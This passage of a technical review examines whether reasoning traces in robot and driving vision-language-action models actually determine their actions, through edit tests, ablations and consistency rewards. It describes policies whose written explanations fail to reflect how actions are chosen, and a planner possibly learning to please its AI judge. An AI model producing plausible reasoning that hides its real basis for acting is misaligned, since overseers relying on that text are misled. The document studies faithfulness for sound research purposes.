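Vectors had a larger advantage when the message had to be very short. On three sets of questions about robot tasks and everyday scenes, the student averaged about 53 points with six vectors, while the teacher averaged 46 when limited to six tokens of text. However, the teacher had never been trained to be that brief. A version trained to reason in about 50 tokens averaged 48. The student performed best with six vectors and worse with 30 or 100, although the extra vectors could hold far more information.

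## Editing the text to see whether the action changes

We can tell from Fast-ThinkAct's architecture that its decoded text cannot steer the robot. In most reasoning VLAs, we can't tell from the architecture whether the network uses the trace, because the trace is in the same context as the image and the user's instruction, and the network can draw on all three when it produces the action. To find out, an experimenter replaces the trace, keeps the image, instruction and weights the same, and has the network produce the action again.

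Suppose the arm with a camera has written "pick up the red block" while a person in view points at the red block. An engineer could change "red" to "blue", replace the trace with nonsense, or put the same words back to check that the editing itself does no harm. The table shows what three actors would pick up.

| Actor | Same words | "Blue" for "red" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trace | Red block | Blue block | Hard to predict |
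| Follows the finger | Red block | Red block | Red block |
| Follows the finger, but odd or conflicting text confuses it | Red block | Nothing | Nothing |

When the trace is edited to say "blue", an actor that follows the words and an actor that gets confused both fail to pick up the red block. The success rate doesn't distinguish between them, so the experimenter also needs to record what the arm did instead.

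Robots complicate this test because they act many times in a row. The first action after the text is edited moves the arm and changes what the camera sees, so the image is strictly fixed only for that action. A success rate over a whole task also includes everything that follows from it.

### A person rewrites the trace

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, to write a reasoning trace before it acts. The trace always has the same six parts.

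| Part | Content when the robot is holding a carrot that belongs in a red bowl |
|---|---|
| Task | The request in other words |
| Plan | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it |
| Subtask | Move to the red bowl |
| Move | Move right |
| Gripper | Position of the gripper in the image |
| Objects | Name and bounding box of each object |

The network then produces the action from the image, the instruction and this text, so the text is only a partial bottleneck. Other pretrained models wrote most of the training traces for 60,000 recorded demonstrations. As in RT-H, a script derived the "move" line from the arm's recorded movements, so in training this line roughly described the correct action and was useful for predicting it.

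The traces raised success by 28 points on average over the same model without them. They also helped to explain failures. In one trial the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and the trace had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could still write one plan and carry out another, although they often found a strong correlation between traces and actions. A correlation in a log of text and actions can't show whether the text or the choice of action came first.

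Their correction test is better evidence. It covered three of the hardest kinds of task: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that isn't yellow. On its own, the robot succeeded in 32% of trials. With corrections, an operator could interrupt once per trial and type something like "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT used this feedback to rewrite the trace, and the policy kept the new version for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%.

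The operator's words could reach the arm only through the rewritten trace, so the trace must have changed what the arm did. The experiment had no control in which the operator interrupted but the change to the trace was irrelevant. However, two other policies, OpenVLA without traces and the much larger RT-2-X, received similar feedback in their instructions and improved less. Interrupting with good advice was apparently not enough to produce the full gain, though these two policies had also never learned to use a trace.

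Conclusions about ordinary runs are harder to draw. The operator knew things the policy had got wrong, such as where the screwdriver was, and could choose when to step in. A trace that the policy writes for itself contains only information the network could also get from the image and the instruction.

### When the instruction and the trace name different objects

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a new reasoning trace before every ten actions. The policy's training included reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its reasoning. Every trace in the main experiment started as the policy's own writing, so the study needed no human corrections.

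Their edit replaces each object name in a text with another from a list of 29, so "turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite and ran 600 simulated episodes for each row of the table.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then names swapped | 76.5% |
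| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The 59.3% result came from running the network twice every ten actions. The first run received the correct instruction, and the experimenters kept its trace but discarded its actions. The second run received the swapped instruction and that trace, and its actions moved the robot. The names of the correct objects could therefore reach the arm only through the trace, much as Hi Robot's actor gets the goal only from the planner's command, although that actor is not also given a wrong instruction.

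Swapping names in the instruction cost 85.8 points when the policy wrote its trace from the swapped version. The correct trace recovered 47.8 of them, or 56%. Success improved on all ten tasks, by 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack and by 87 for turning on the stove. If the choice of trace made no difference, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance that all ten improve would be

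1 / 2¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.001

This establishes the direction of the effect, but the effect was smaller than Trinh and colleagues had expected. Before running this condition, they predicted in writing that the correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the 97.3%, but the remaining gap was 38.0 points. By their own criteria, a gap this large refutes their hypothesis that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the robot goes for.

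The experimenters had also expected a wrong instruction to do less harm than a wrong trace, but it did more. Success was 59.3% with a wrong instruction and a right trace, and 76.5% with the reverse. The comparison is rough because they drew new names for every episode when they edited the trace, but only once per task and run when they edited the instruction. With only ten tasks, they report no significance test for the difference.

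In five recorded episodes, the instruction was to turn on the stove and only the trace was wrong. In two of them the trace named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for the cream cheese. In the other three it named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the robot turned on the stove. Most names on the list belong to objects missing from this scene, so the average loss of 20.8 points may understate how readily the robot follows a name it can match to something in view. Five episodes are too few to be sure, and the success rates measure only the original goal, not how often the robot pursued the altered one.

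### Why the same edit mattered less in other suites

Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped names in the trace on all four LIBERO suites while keeping the instruction correct. Those experiments used slightly different software, which is why the loss on the Goal suite is 19.3 points here and 20.8 above.

| Suite | Scenes | Possible tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | Ten different goals, all possible in the same scene | 19.3 |
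| Spatial | 1 | Always a bowl onto a plate, with two identical bowls | 6.2 |
| Long | 9 | Ten goals, with only one scene shared by two tasks | 4.7 |
| Object | 10 | Always something into a basket, one task per scene | 3.2 |

The pattern matches that of Lian and colleagues' image-only model, which failed only on Goal. In the other suites, a robot can infer most of the task from the image. Every Spatial task involves moving a bowl, and the starting arrangement hints at which one. In Long, recognising the kitchen or living room is usually enough to identify the task.

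The robot could still get most of what it needed from the picture and the rest from the correct instruction, so the losses of 3 to 6 points don't mean that DeepThinkVLA can't read its trace. An edit test can detect the use of text only on tasks where the text makes a difference.

### What the correct trace may have contributed

The 47.8 points reflect two changes at once, since the experimenters both removed a wrong trace and supplied a right one. Pairing the swapped instruction with a blank trace would separate the two effects, but Trinh and colleagues did not run that condition, which they list among the missing controls.

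Testing the robot with no trace could matter most where the verb identifies the task. The edit changes only names, so "turn on the cream cheese box" still begins with "turn on", and only one of the ten tasks does. With no trace to mislead it, the robot might have gone to the stove anyway. The correct trace also raised success most on this task, from 3.3% to 90.0%. The verb helps little with "put the bowl on the plate", because five other tasks also start with "put the". On that task, the correct trace raised success by only 18 points.

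The editing procedure itself could also have had an effect, because it duplicated the markers that open and close the trace in the input. When Trinh and colleagues put an unaltered trace back in this way, the next action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. They checked this at a single moment of one task and did not measure the effect on success. Part of the 38-point gap could come from the duplicated markers, and part from having two contradictory texts in the input.

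These results all come from one model on ten simulated tasks, and other models may weigh the texts differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test from another paper, *TRAP*, that paired traces with instructions for a different task. The GraspVLA policy completed the trace's task in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instruction's task.

### A driving command and a driving path

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to driving models at the carmaker Li Auto. Each test covers one decision from one image, so the image stays fixed.

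The two training tasks start from the same model. In underground car parks, the model must give a command, such as turning right towards the exit. On open roads, it must give five points on a path towards a target, such as a parked car. In both tasks, it writes a trace first.

One edit swapped words like "left" and "right" in the model's own trace. Another replaced the trace for every picture with the same text. For commands, this text describes a right-turn exit sign and ends with "turn right". For paths, it describes a silver SUV about 15 metres ahead and recommends steering towards it on the right. F1 measures command accuracy on a scale up to 100, and path error is the average distance from the correct points.

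| Trace | Commands, F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| Model's own, directions reversed | 16.80 | 1.88 m |
| Same fixed text for every picture | 11.84 | 2.00 m |

The score for commands fell sharply to near 12, which is plausible for a model that follows the fixed text and answers "turn right" to about 5,000 pictures regardless of what they show. The path's error grew by only 17 centimetres, or 9%, even though the text described a different road and often a different target.

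Reversing the directions is a weaker test for paths than for commands, because the path traces don't always contain direction words to reverse. Using the fixed text avoids this problem. But most paths lead roughly forward, so even a model that followed the wrong text might stay within a few metres of the right points.

Lin and colleagues also measured the influence of image and text with two scores. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction, z the trace and a the correct output. The visual conditional contribution (VCC) and the reasoning conditional contribution (RCC) are

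VCC = log p(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | ṽ, ℓ)

RCC = log p(a | v, ℓ, z) − log p(a | v, ℓ, z̃)

Here ṽ is a black picture and z̃ is a trace of the same length made up of padding tokens. A score of zero means blanking the input leaves the probability of the correct output unchanged, and a higher score means the input supports the correct output more. The published values are averages over the test set.

| Output | VCC (image) | RCC (trace) |
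|---|---|---|
| Command | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Path | 0.48 | 0.09 |

If these are natural logarithms, blanking the trace divides the typical probability of the correct command by e^1.81 ≈ 6.1 and that of the correct path by only e^0.09 ≈ 1.1. Blanking the image divides the command's probability by about 1.3 and the path's by about 1.6. The trace affected the command far more than the path, which agrees with the results of the edits.

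The image still matters despite its low score for commands, because the model needed it to write the trace. Once the trace ends with "turn right", the image probably has little to add. Black images and empty traces are also unlike the model's normal inputs, which may explain some of the effect.

### Following an argument or copying its last line

The edits don't establish Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the model follows the reasoning in the trace rather than simply matching words. In their example of a reversed trace, the text still refers to a left-turn sign for the elevator but now ends with a decision to turn right. The model would turn left if it followed the description of the sign and right if it copied the last stated decision. The low score suggests that it mostly copied the decision.

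An experimenter could separate the two by changing the sign in the description and deleting the conclusion. Lin and colleagues also trained a version with shorter traces, which would suit this test because the published example ends before any decision. That version scored 73.85 on commands, but they don't report editing its traces.

If the command depends only on the last line of the trace, a reader can tell from that line what the car will do, but the reasons above it may not have affected the choice.

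### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues then trained a model to give the command before writing the explanation, an order they call decide-then-explain. Editing the explanation can't change a command the model has already given, so the RCC must be zero and doesn't need to be measured.

| Training | Order when tested | Commands, F1 | RCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | Command only | 73.49 | – |
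| Trace first | Trace first | 72.14 | 1.81 |
| Command first | Command first | 74.50 | 0 |
| Half of each | Trace first | 71.71 | 0.31 |
| Half of each | Command first | 74.04 | 0 |

Decide-then-explain scored 2.4 points higher than writing the trace first. But the two models were also trained differently, so, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show that the order at run time caused the gain.

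The model trained on both orders allows a cleaner comparison because its weights are the same in both tests. It scored 2.3 points higher when it gave the command before the trace, so writing the trace first seems to do some harm here, at least in a model with this training.

The gain over the model without traces, from 73.49 to 74.50, must have another cause, because neither model uses a trace to choose its action. Training on explanations probably improved what the network extracts from the image. The same thing happened with language-shaped learning and the version of π0.5 that was trained on subtasks but didn't generate them.

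Writing a trace before the decision sometimes helps. An earlier version of the driving model, with no driving-specific training before this task, improved from 63.73 to 68.89 when it wrote one first. On LIBERO-90, a larger set of simulated robot tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 62.0% of trials without traces, 67.1% with the trace first and 69.2% with the action first. The last two figures have the same confound as the driving results.

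When writing the trace first, the model trained only on that order and the model trained on both orders were almost equally accurate, at 72.14 and 71.71. But the trace had much more influence in one than in the other, with an RCC of 1.81 compared with 0.31. Anyone who wants to rely on a trace therefore can't judge its influence from the output order or the accuracy.

### When the text changes the action in the wrong way

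An edit can affect a robot without making it do what the new words describe. Karnik, Lee and colleagues found this in DeepThinkVLA (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026), using a version of LIBERO with altered textures and lighting and added objects. They ran the same 100 episodes with different traces but kept the instruction correct. The right-hand column gives the share of edited ten-action sequences in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

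| Trace | Success | Different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about what the gripper holds reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Claims about which object it is reversed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Claims about positions reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Intended action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Nonsense | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 points. The gripper column shows that the edits reached the actor. But changing "grasp" to "release", the edit most directly related to the gripper, altered fewer gripper commands than nonsense did, and about as many as deleting the trace. No edit measurably changed how close the gripper came to its target object.

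These figures don't quite match the average loss of about 8 points that Trinh and colleagues measured over the four suites after swapping names in the trace. The scenes and the edits differ, so the two sets of results may still be compatible. In both, a wrong trace does limited damage when the instruction is right.

Karnik and colleagues also tested whether better text leads to better behaviour. They trained a separate model to predict whether an unfinished trace will turn out correct. When that seems unlikely, the model shifts the choice of the next word towards continuations more likely to be correct, without changing the policy's weights. In DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements about what the gripper holds rose from 69% to 90%. Success over 1,509 episodes stayed at about 78%, with 68 failures turning into successes and 77 successes turning into failures.

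The same method helped Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. Another AI model judged 90.0% of its traces correct, up from 75.9%. On 300 difficult clips, the simulated car's collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Karnik and colleagues had chosen these clips because the car originally strayed far from the correct route, so some improvement might have come from chance alone. But a rival method left the collision rate on the same clips at 15.3%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not significant.

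Editing the text directly can also change the action. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the experimenters replaced this with text about stopping for the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop, and its error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

### Why an edit can't show how much the text normally matters

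A successful edit shows that the text can change the action, but not that the text determines the action when nobody edits it. Suppose one robot arm always follows the trace, and another follows the pointing finger unless the trace contradicts it. Both pick up the blue block when "red" is replaced with "blue" in the trace. In an ordinary run, where the finger and the trace agree, only the first arm depends on the trace.

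If a robot arm acts the same after its trace is deleted, it may still normally use the trace, because it could fall back on another cue, such as a pointing finger. In DeepThinkVLA, for example, the correct trace raised the model's success from 11.5% to 59.3% when the instruction was wrong, but the model did at least as well without any trace when the instruction was right.

We can try to calculate what share of the work the trace does from the four success rates on the Goal suite. Making both texts wrong costs 85.8 points. If the trace goes wrong first, it accounts for 20.8 of them. If the instruction goes wrong first, the trace accounts for the remaining 47.8:

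20.8 / 85.8 ≈ 24%

47.8 / 85.8 ≈ 56%

The two answers differ because the instruction and the trace each partly make up for the loss of the other. The arithmetic is approximate because the edits weren't identical across conditions, but more careful edits would not remove the problem. As long as each text can substitute for the other, the share of the effect attributed to the trace depends on which text the experimenter changes first.

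## Policies that explain in text but can act from the image

Designers usually train a reasoning VLA to copy demonstrations or complete tasks, and neither objective measures whether the action came from the image, the instruction or the reasoning trace.

### What the reward leaves open

Suppose the arm with a camera writes a trace while a person points at the wanted block. The trace names the right colour in 90% of trials, and the arm can read the pointing finger correctly in 95%. If the reward is 1 for the wanted block and 0 otherwise, following the trace earns 0.90 on average and following the finger earns 0.95. Training on success therefore pushes the arm slightly towards ignoring its own text. If both cues were equally accurate, the reward wouldn't favour either.

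The trace adds no facts about the scene, so reading it helps the policy only if the written steps make the choice easier, as they did for GPT-4 in multiplication. But as with language-shaped learning, training on text can improve performance even if the action doesn't depend on the text. A policy may therefore perform better because it learned to write, even though readers can't tell from its text how it chose.

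Copying demonstrations adds a complication. Let o be the image and instruction, z the annotated trace and a the demonstrated action. Training minimises

L = −log p(z | o) − log p(a | z, o)

The first term trains the network to write like the annotator, and the second trains it to predict the action from everything available. If o already determines a, the network can minimize the second term without using z, just as it can ignore an instruction that the image makes redundant.

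However, the annotator often knows what happened next. For their driving data, Foutter and colleagues gave Google's Gemini model the path the car went on to take, and asked it to explain the car's behaviour from the scene without mentioning that path. Such text can contain hints about the action that are hard to get from the image, so reading it during training helps the network. At run time, the network has to produce these hints from its own prediction of the path. It has also learned from explanations of decisions that had already been made.

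### Policies that train with traces and run without them

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) investigated why traces like those of Zawalski and colleagues help robots. They trained several versions of a policy on the same demonstrations and traces, varying when the trace was present. They call the recipes that avoid writing a trace at run time "ECoT-Lite".

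| Training | Learns to write traces | Actions can use traces in training | Text at run time | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full traces | Yes | Yes | Trace | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | Yes | Yes, with parts randomly removed | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training | Yes, before learning actions | No | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Co-training | Yes, in separate examples | No | None | 69.3% | – |
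| Scaffolding | No | Yes, with parts randomly removed | None | 70.3% | – |
| Filler | No | No | Dots | 63.4–63.9% | – |

The LIBERO-90 figures are averages over 13,500 simulated episodes per policy, some with objects moved or added. The real-robot figures come from 444 trials across four policies.

On LIBERO-90, full traces gained 9.2 points over standard training, and the dropout policy gained 9.0 without writing anything at run time. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from training. Scaffolding, which differs from dropout only in that the policy never learns to write the traces, scored 6.1 points lower. Co-training taught the policy to write traces but never put a trace and an action in the same example, and it gained only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write traces improves the network's internal representations, and that access to the traces helps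 it use those representations to choose actions. The filler result is evidence against extra computation as the explanation, at least for this one-billion-parameter model.

Removing the text hurt performance more on the real robot. The dropout policy here was the model released by Zawalski and colleagues, which can run without traces because many of its training examples lacked them. The full-trace result apparently comes from the same weights, so the drop from 77.5% to 60.4% measures the effect of writing the trace at run time. The drop is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Without the trace, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. It put a screw in a bowl in 67% of trials with the trace and 17% without, though each task had few trials. Performance did not drop when the robot had to place objects to the left or right of something.

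Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for the network to memorise what the traces would contain. The real-world tasks were more varied and included unfamiliar objects. Even on these, pre-training improved on standard training by 19 points without any text at run time, compared with 27 points for full traces.

Neither experiment shows that the robot follows every statement it writes. Some published traces describe things incorrectly or include things that aren't there, and the robot completed the task anyway.

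### What reinforcement learning changed in DeepThinkVLA

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, argue that a trace learned by imitation doesn't affect the actions, and that reinforcement learning on task success makes the actions depend on it. Their policy is the one used in the edit tests with swapped object names. It is built on π0-FAST, an existing robot policy. It writes its trace one token at a time, then fills 70 action slots in a single pass, seven numbers for each of ten steps. Every slot can use the image, the instruction, the trace and the other slots, so the trace is only a partial bottleneck. Yin and colleagues generate the actions in a separate pass because having π0-FAST generate both trace and actions token by token lowered its LIBERO score from 85.5% to 81.3%.

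In the first of two training stages, the policy copies demonstrations with 273,465 annotated frames. A large model wrote the annotations for moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model annotated the frames between. In the second stage, the policy attempts tasks in simulation and receives a reward for success and a small one for correctly formatted text, but none for the content of the trace.

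The second stage uses a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt with reward R gets the score

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training applies this score to every token of the attempt, text and action alike. If six of eight attempts succeed, and we leave out the formatting reward, every token in a successful attempt gets +0.58 and every token in a failed one −1.73. A sentence that the action ignored gets the same credit as one that guided it. The method can strengthen the link between text and action if better traces lead to more successes, but it doesn't require such a link.

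Yin and colleagues tested the policy after changing the simulated arm's joint limits so that the same plan needed different movements. In some runs, they replaced the trace with placeholders.

| Policy | Trace | Usual dynamics | Changed dynamics | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| Imitation only | Own | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| Imitation only | Placeholders | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
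| After reinforcement learning | Own | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | Placeholders | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

The policy trained only by imitation lost 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 that π0-FAST lost without any reasoning. Yin and colleagues take this to mean that the policy's trace had no causal influence on its actions. After reinforcement learning, the policy lost 24.4 points, or 27.7 with the trace masked, which they see as evidence that the trace had begun to influence its actions.

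The placeholder results don't support this account. Under changed dynamics, masking the trace with placeholders lowered success by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and by 3.8 points after it, so the trace was already about as useful after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning raised success by 7.8 points with the trace and by 8.3 with placeholders. Most of the added robustness therefore seems to come from practice in moving the arm rather than from a stronger link to the text. The two losses are similar in size but start from different success rates. Under the same changed dynamics, the imitation-only policy still succeeded 10.9 points more often than π0-FAST.

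A version of DeepThinkVLA trained without traces scored 92.7% on ordinary LIBERO after imitation learning and 93.8% after reinforcement learning. Training with traces therefore added 4.1 points before reinforcement learning and 3.2 after. Most of that gain remained when placeholders replaced the trace, as in the ECoT-Lite results on LIBERO-90. Yin and colleagues report no test of the version trained without traces under changed dynamics. Such a test would show how much of the improved robustness depends on traces at all.

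The policy does respond to text when it has some. Replacing the trace with random content lowered the LIBERO average to 85.1% and the Goal suite to 60.2%, although replacing it with placeholders did almost no harm. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that the policy uses a coherent trace when there is one and falls back on the image when there isn't. It is unclear from their figures whether they ran this test before or after reinforcement learning.

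### Driving from speed and past positions

A driving model can also bypass its trace by using other text. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 situations from recorded drives that let them remove each kind of information separately. The model receives camera images and a written summary of the car's current state, recent positions and route, then writes a trace and plans a path. GPT-4.1 wrote the training traces with the human driver's future path in its prompt, so these traces, too, explain a path that was already given.

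Song and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model several times, leaving out different parts of the data. Removing the written summary lowered planning scores sharply, while removing the trace changed them little. A version trained on only the summary, without images or the trace, did as well as the complete version or better. They infer that the trace is a by-product of training and does not drive the plan.

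The ablation doesn't fully support this claim. Training a model without traces can show that good scores don't require them, but not that a model trained with traces ignores them. Song and colleagues also found that the planned path attends more to the summary than to the trace. This suggests that the path relies less on the trace, but attention weights don't measure causal influence. The edit tests on Li Auto's driving model give more direct evidence, and in those tests the path also depended little on the trace.

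Song and colleagues then applied GRPO, with rewards for accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct format. This training did not substantially restore the link between trace and plan. We would expect this, because a path copied from the car's past motion earns the same reward as an equally accurate path based on the trace.

They also propose changing the car's stated speed or past positions slightly and measuring how far the planning score falls, which needs no retraining. A large fall would suggest that the model copies patterns from the summary. But a good planner should also respond to the car's speed, since a car covers 45 metres in three seconds at 15 metres per second and 42 metres at 14. The test therefore depends on judging when a fall is disproportionate.

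### Better paths with the same or worse reasoning

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, could plan a path without relying on its reasoning trace. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a separate action module that reads the language model's whole cache at every layer. The cache has entries for the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as for the trace, and any of them could determine the path. The reward in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) depends on the quality of the reasoning and its consistency with the action, as well as on the quality of the path.

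Foutter and colleagues compared two Alpamayo checkpoints, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which checkpoint's path was closer to the one driven.

The later checkpoint reduced sideways error most reliably when its reasoning trace was better than the earlier checkpoint's, but it also tended to reduce it when the earlier checkpoint's trace was better or when both traces fitted the scene badly. Errors along the direction of travel fell by similar amounts whether both traces fitted the scene well or both fitted it badly.

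Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive, which seems fair for 200 samples split into six groups. A better path with an unchanged trace doesn't prove that the policy bypasses the trace, because a policy that reads "slow down for the cyclist" may have learned to brake better. Cases where the path improved but the trace got worse are harder to explain this way, although a trace can describe the scene less well and still name the right manoeuvre.

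### A critic with five checks

Foutter and colleagues then trained a planner of their own with a reward for consistency. Its trace describes the scene, justifies a move and names a manoeuvre, and the path follows. A critic called Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent. The reward combines path accuracy, a term for correct format and the sum

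log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

where c₁ to c₅ are the critic's probabilities. If all five are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, it is −2.72, so a single break in the chain is expensive.

The table compares this planner with three others on about 20,000 German driving scenarios. All were trained on American data. The "judge" planner earned a reward when a language model found that its reasoning matched the expert's. Except for path error, each figure is the percentage of traces that Gemini judged consistent.

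| Measure | Imitation only | Path reward | Judge | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification follows from the scene | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path carries out the manoeuvre | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
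| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Path error | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Foutter and colleagues report that the critic planner had gains of 4% and 18%, which are differences in percentage points. It scored 61.4%, compared with 57.5% for the judge planner and 43.4% for the path-reward planner. On American roads, its lead over the judge planner was only 2.4 points. Gemini also supplied the labels that trained the critic, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Gemini's verdicts matched the human majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The critic planner's path error was 3.7% higher than with the path reward alone.

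Rewarding only the path also raised full consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%. Training on success can therefore make text and action agree more often, even though the reward doesn't measure agreement. A path that becomes more sensible will match a sensible description more often, whether or not the policy uses that description.

### Consistent text that doesn't drive the action

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful trace, meaning one where changing the text would change the action accordingly, must pass all five checks if the checks are perfect. They point out that passing all five doesn't prove a trace is faithful. Suppose the planner writes "yield" and keeps its speed. The consistency reward can remove this mismatch by making the car brake, or by making the planner write "keep speed" to match the path it was already taking.

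The planner can choose its path from the image even though it writes the text first. While writing, the network can predict the path it will choose, so it can describe the relevant parts of the scene, justify the move and name the right manoeuvre. All five pairs then agree, but replacing the manoeuvre with another might leave the path unchanged. The critic can't detect this because it compares the parts of a finished trace without changing any of them.

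Such a bypass is easier to see when a scene contains an unexpected hazard, because the planner may change its path in response to something its text doesn't mention. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes, and then to judge the planners' responses.

| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both respond and agree |
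|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is the ratio of 7.6% to 4.6%, or about five scenes to three, which is too few to establish a difference. In one scene with an added cyclist, the path-reward planner wrote that it should slow down but sped up, and Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The critic planner wrote that it would brake and did so.

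The critic planner had the most consistent traces of the four planners trained for this comparison, but the first two columns show that its path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and its text in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path responded and the text did not. Some of these may be errors by Gemini or paths that happened to suit the hazard. In any other scenes, the information must have reached the path from the image without appearing in the text.

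## Design measures that make text the only path

The critic planner's path could respond to hazards that its text left out, because the planner still had the image when it chose the path. Rewarding consistent text doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, a designer has to change what the actor receives. Cached state, probabilities and private codes also require changing what the actor receives, but the change is different for each.

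### A fresh call for the actor

When planner and actor share a network, they often share its cache too, and the cache entries for "red" depend on the image. To fix this, a designer can end the planner's run, keep only its text, and start the actor's run with an empty cache, so that the network computes new entries for "red" from the message alone. Both runs can use the same weights, because the weights contain no information about the current scene. Passing characters is also safer than passing the planner's tokens, because a tokeniser can often split the same word in several ways, and the split isn't visible on the screen.

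*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested separate calls on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using an early Claude model from Anthropic. The model split each question into subquestions and answered each in a new context. When the question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call received only the question of when The Shins formed, and another received only the same question about Paramore. A last call received the original question with the subquestions and their answers. For comparison, the model also wrote subquestions and answers in a single context.

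| Measure | Ordinary reasoning trace | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change when the reasoning contains an added error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the increase in the second row came from the question-and-answer format, which had nearly the same effect in a single context. Separate contexts mattered more when the user suggested a wrong answer. A call asked only to date The Shins never receives the suggestion. The last call does receive it, which may be why accuracy still fell by 9 points. The method also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes kept repeating them.

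*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* later removed the question from the last call as well. Reinforcement learning rewards the network with

R = ln p(answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | reasoning₀)

where the subscript 0 marks the untrained model and the reasoning it wrote for the same question. The table compares this model with one that trained the same way but kept the question.

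| Task | Untrained | Reasoning and question | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

With the bottleneck, scores barely fell on three tasks but dropped 13 points on MMLU. Perhaps 150 tokens were too few to both restate the answer options and reason about them, though the paper does not test this.

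Damaging the reasoning lowered the strict model's score by 8.9 points more than the other model's, on average over tasks and types of damage. Some of this difference follows from the design, because the other model could still use the question. A strict model can also work out the answer while it reads the question and then write reasoning to fit. The paper therefore claims only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it describes how the model computed it.

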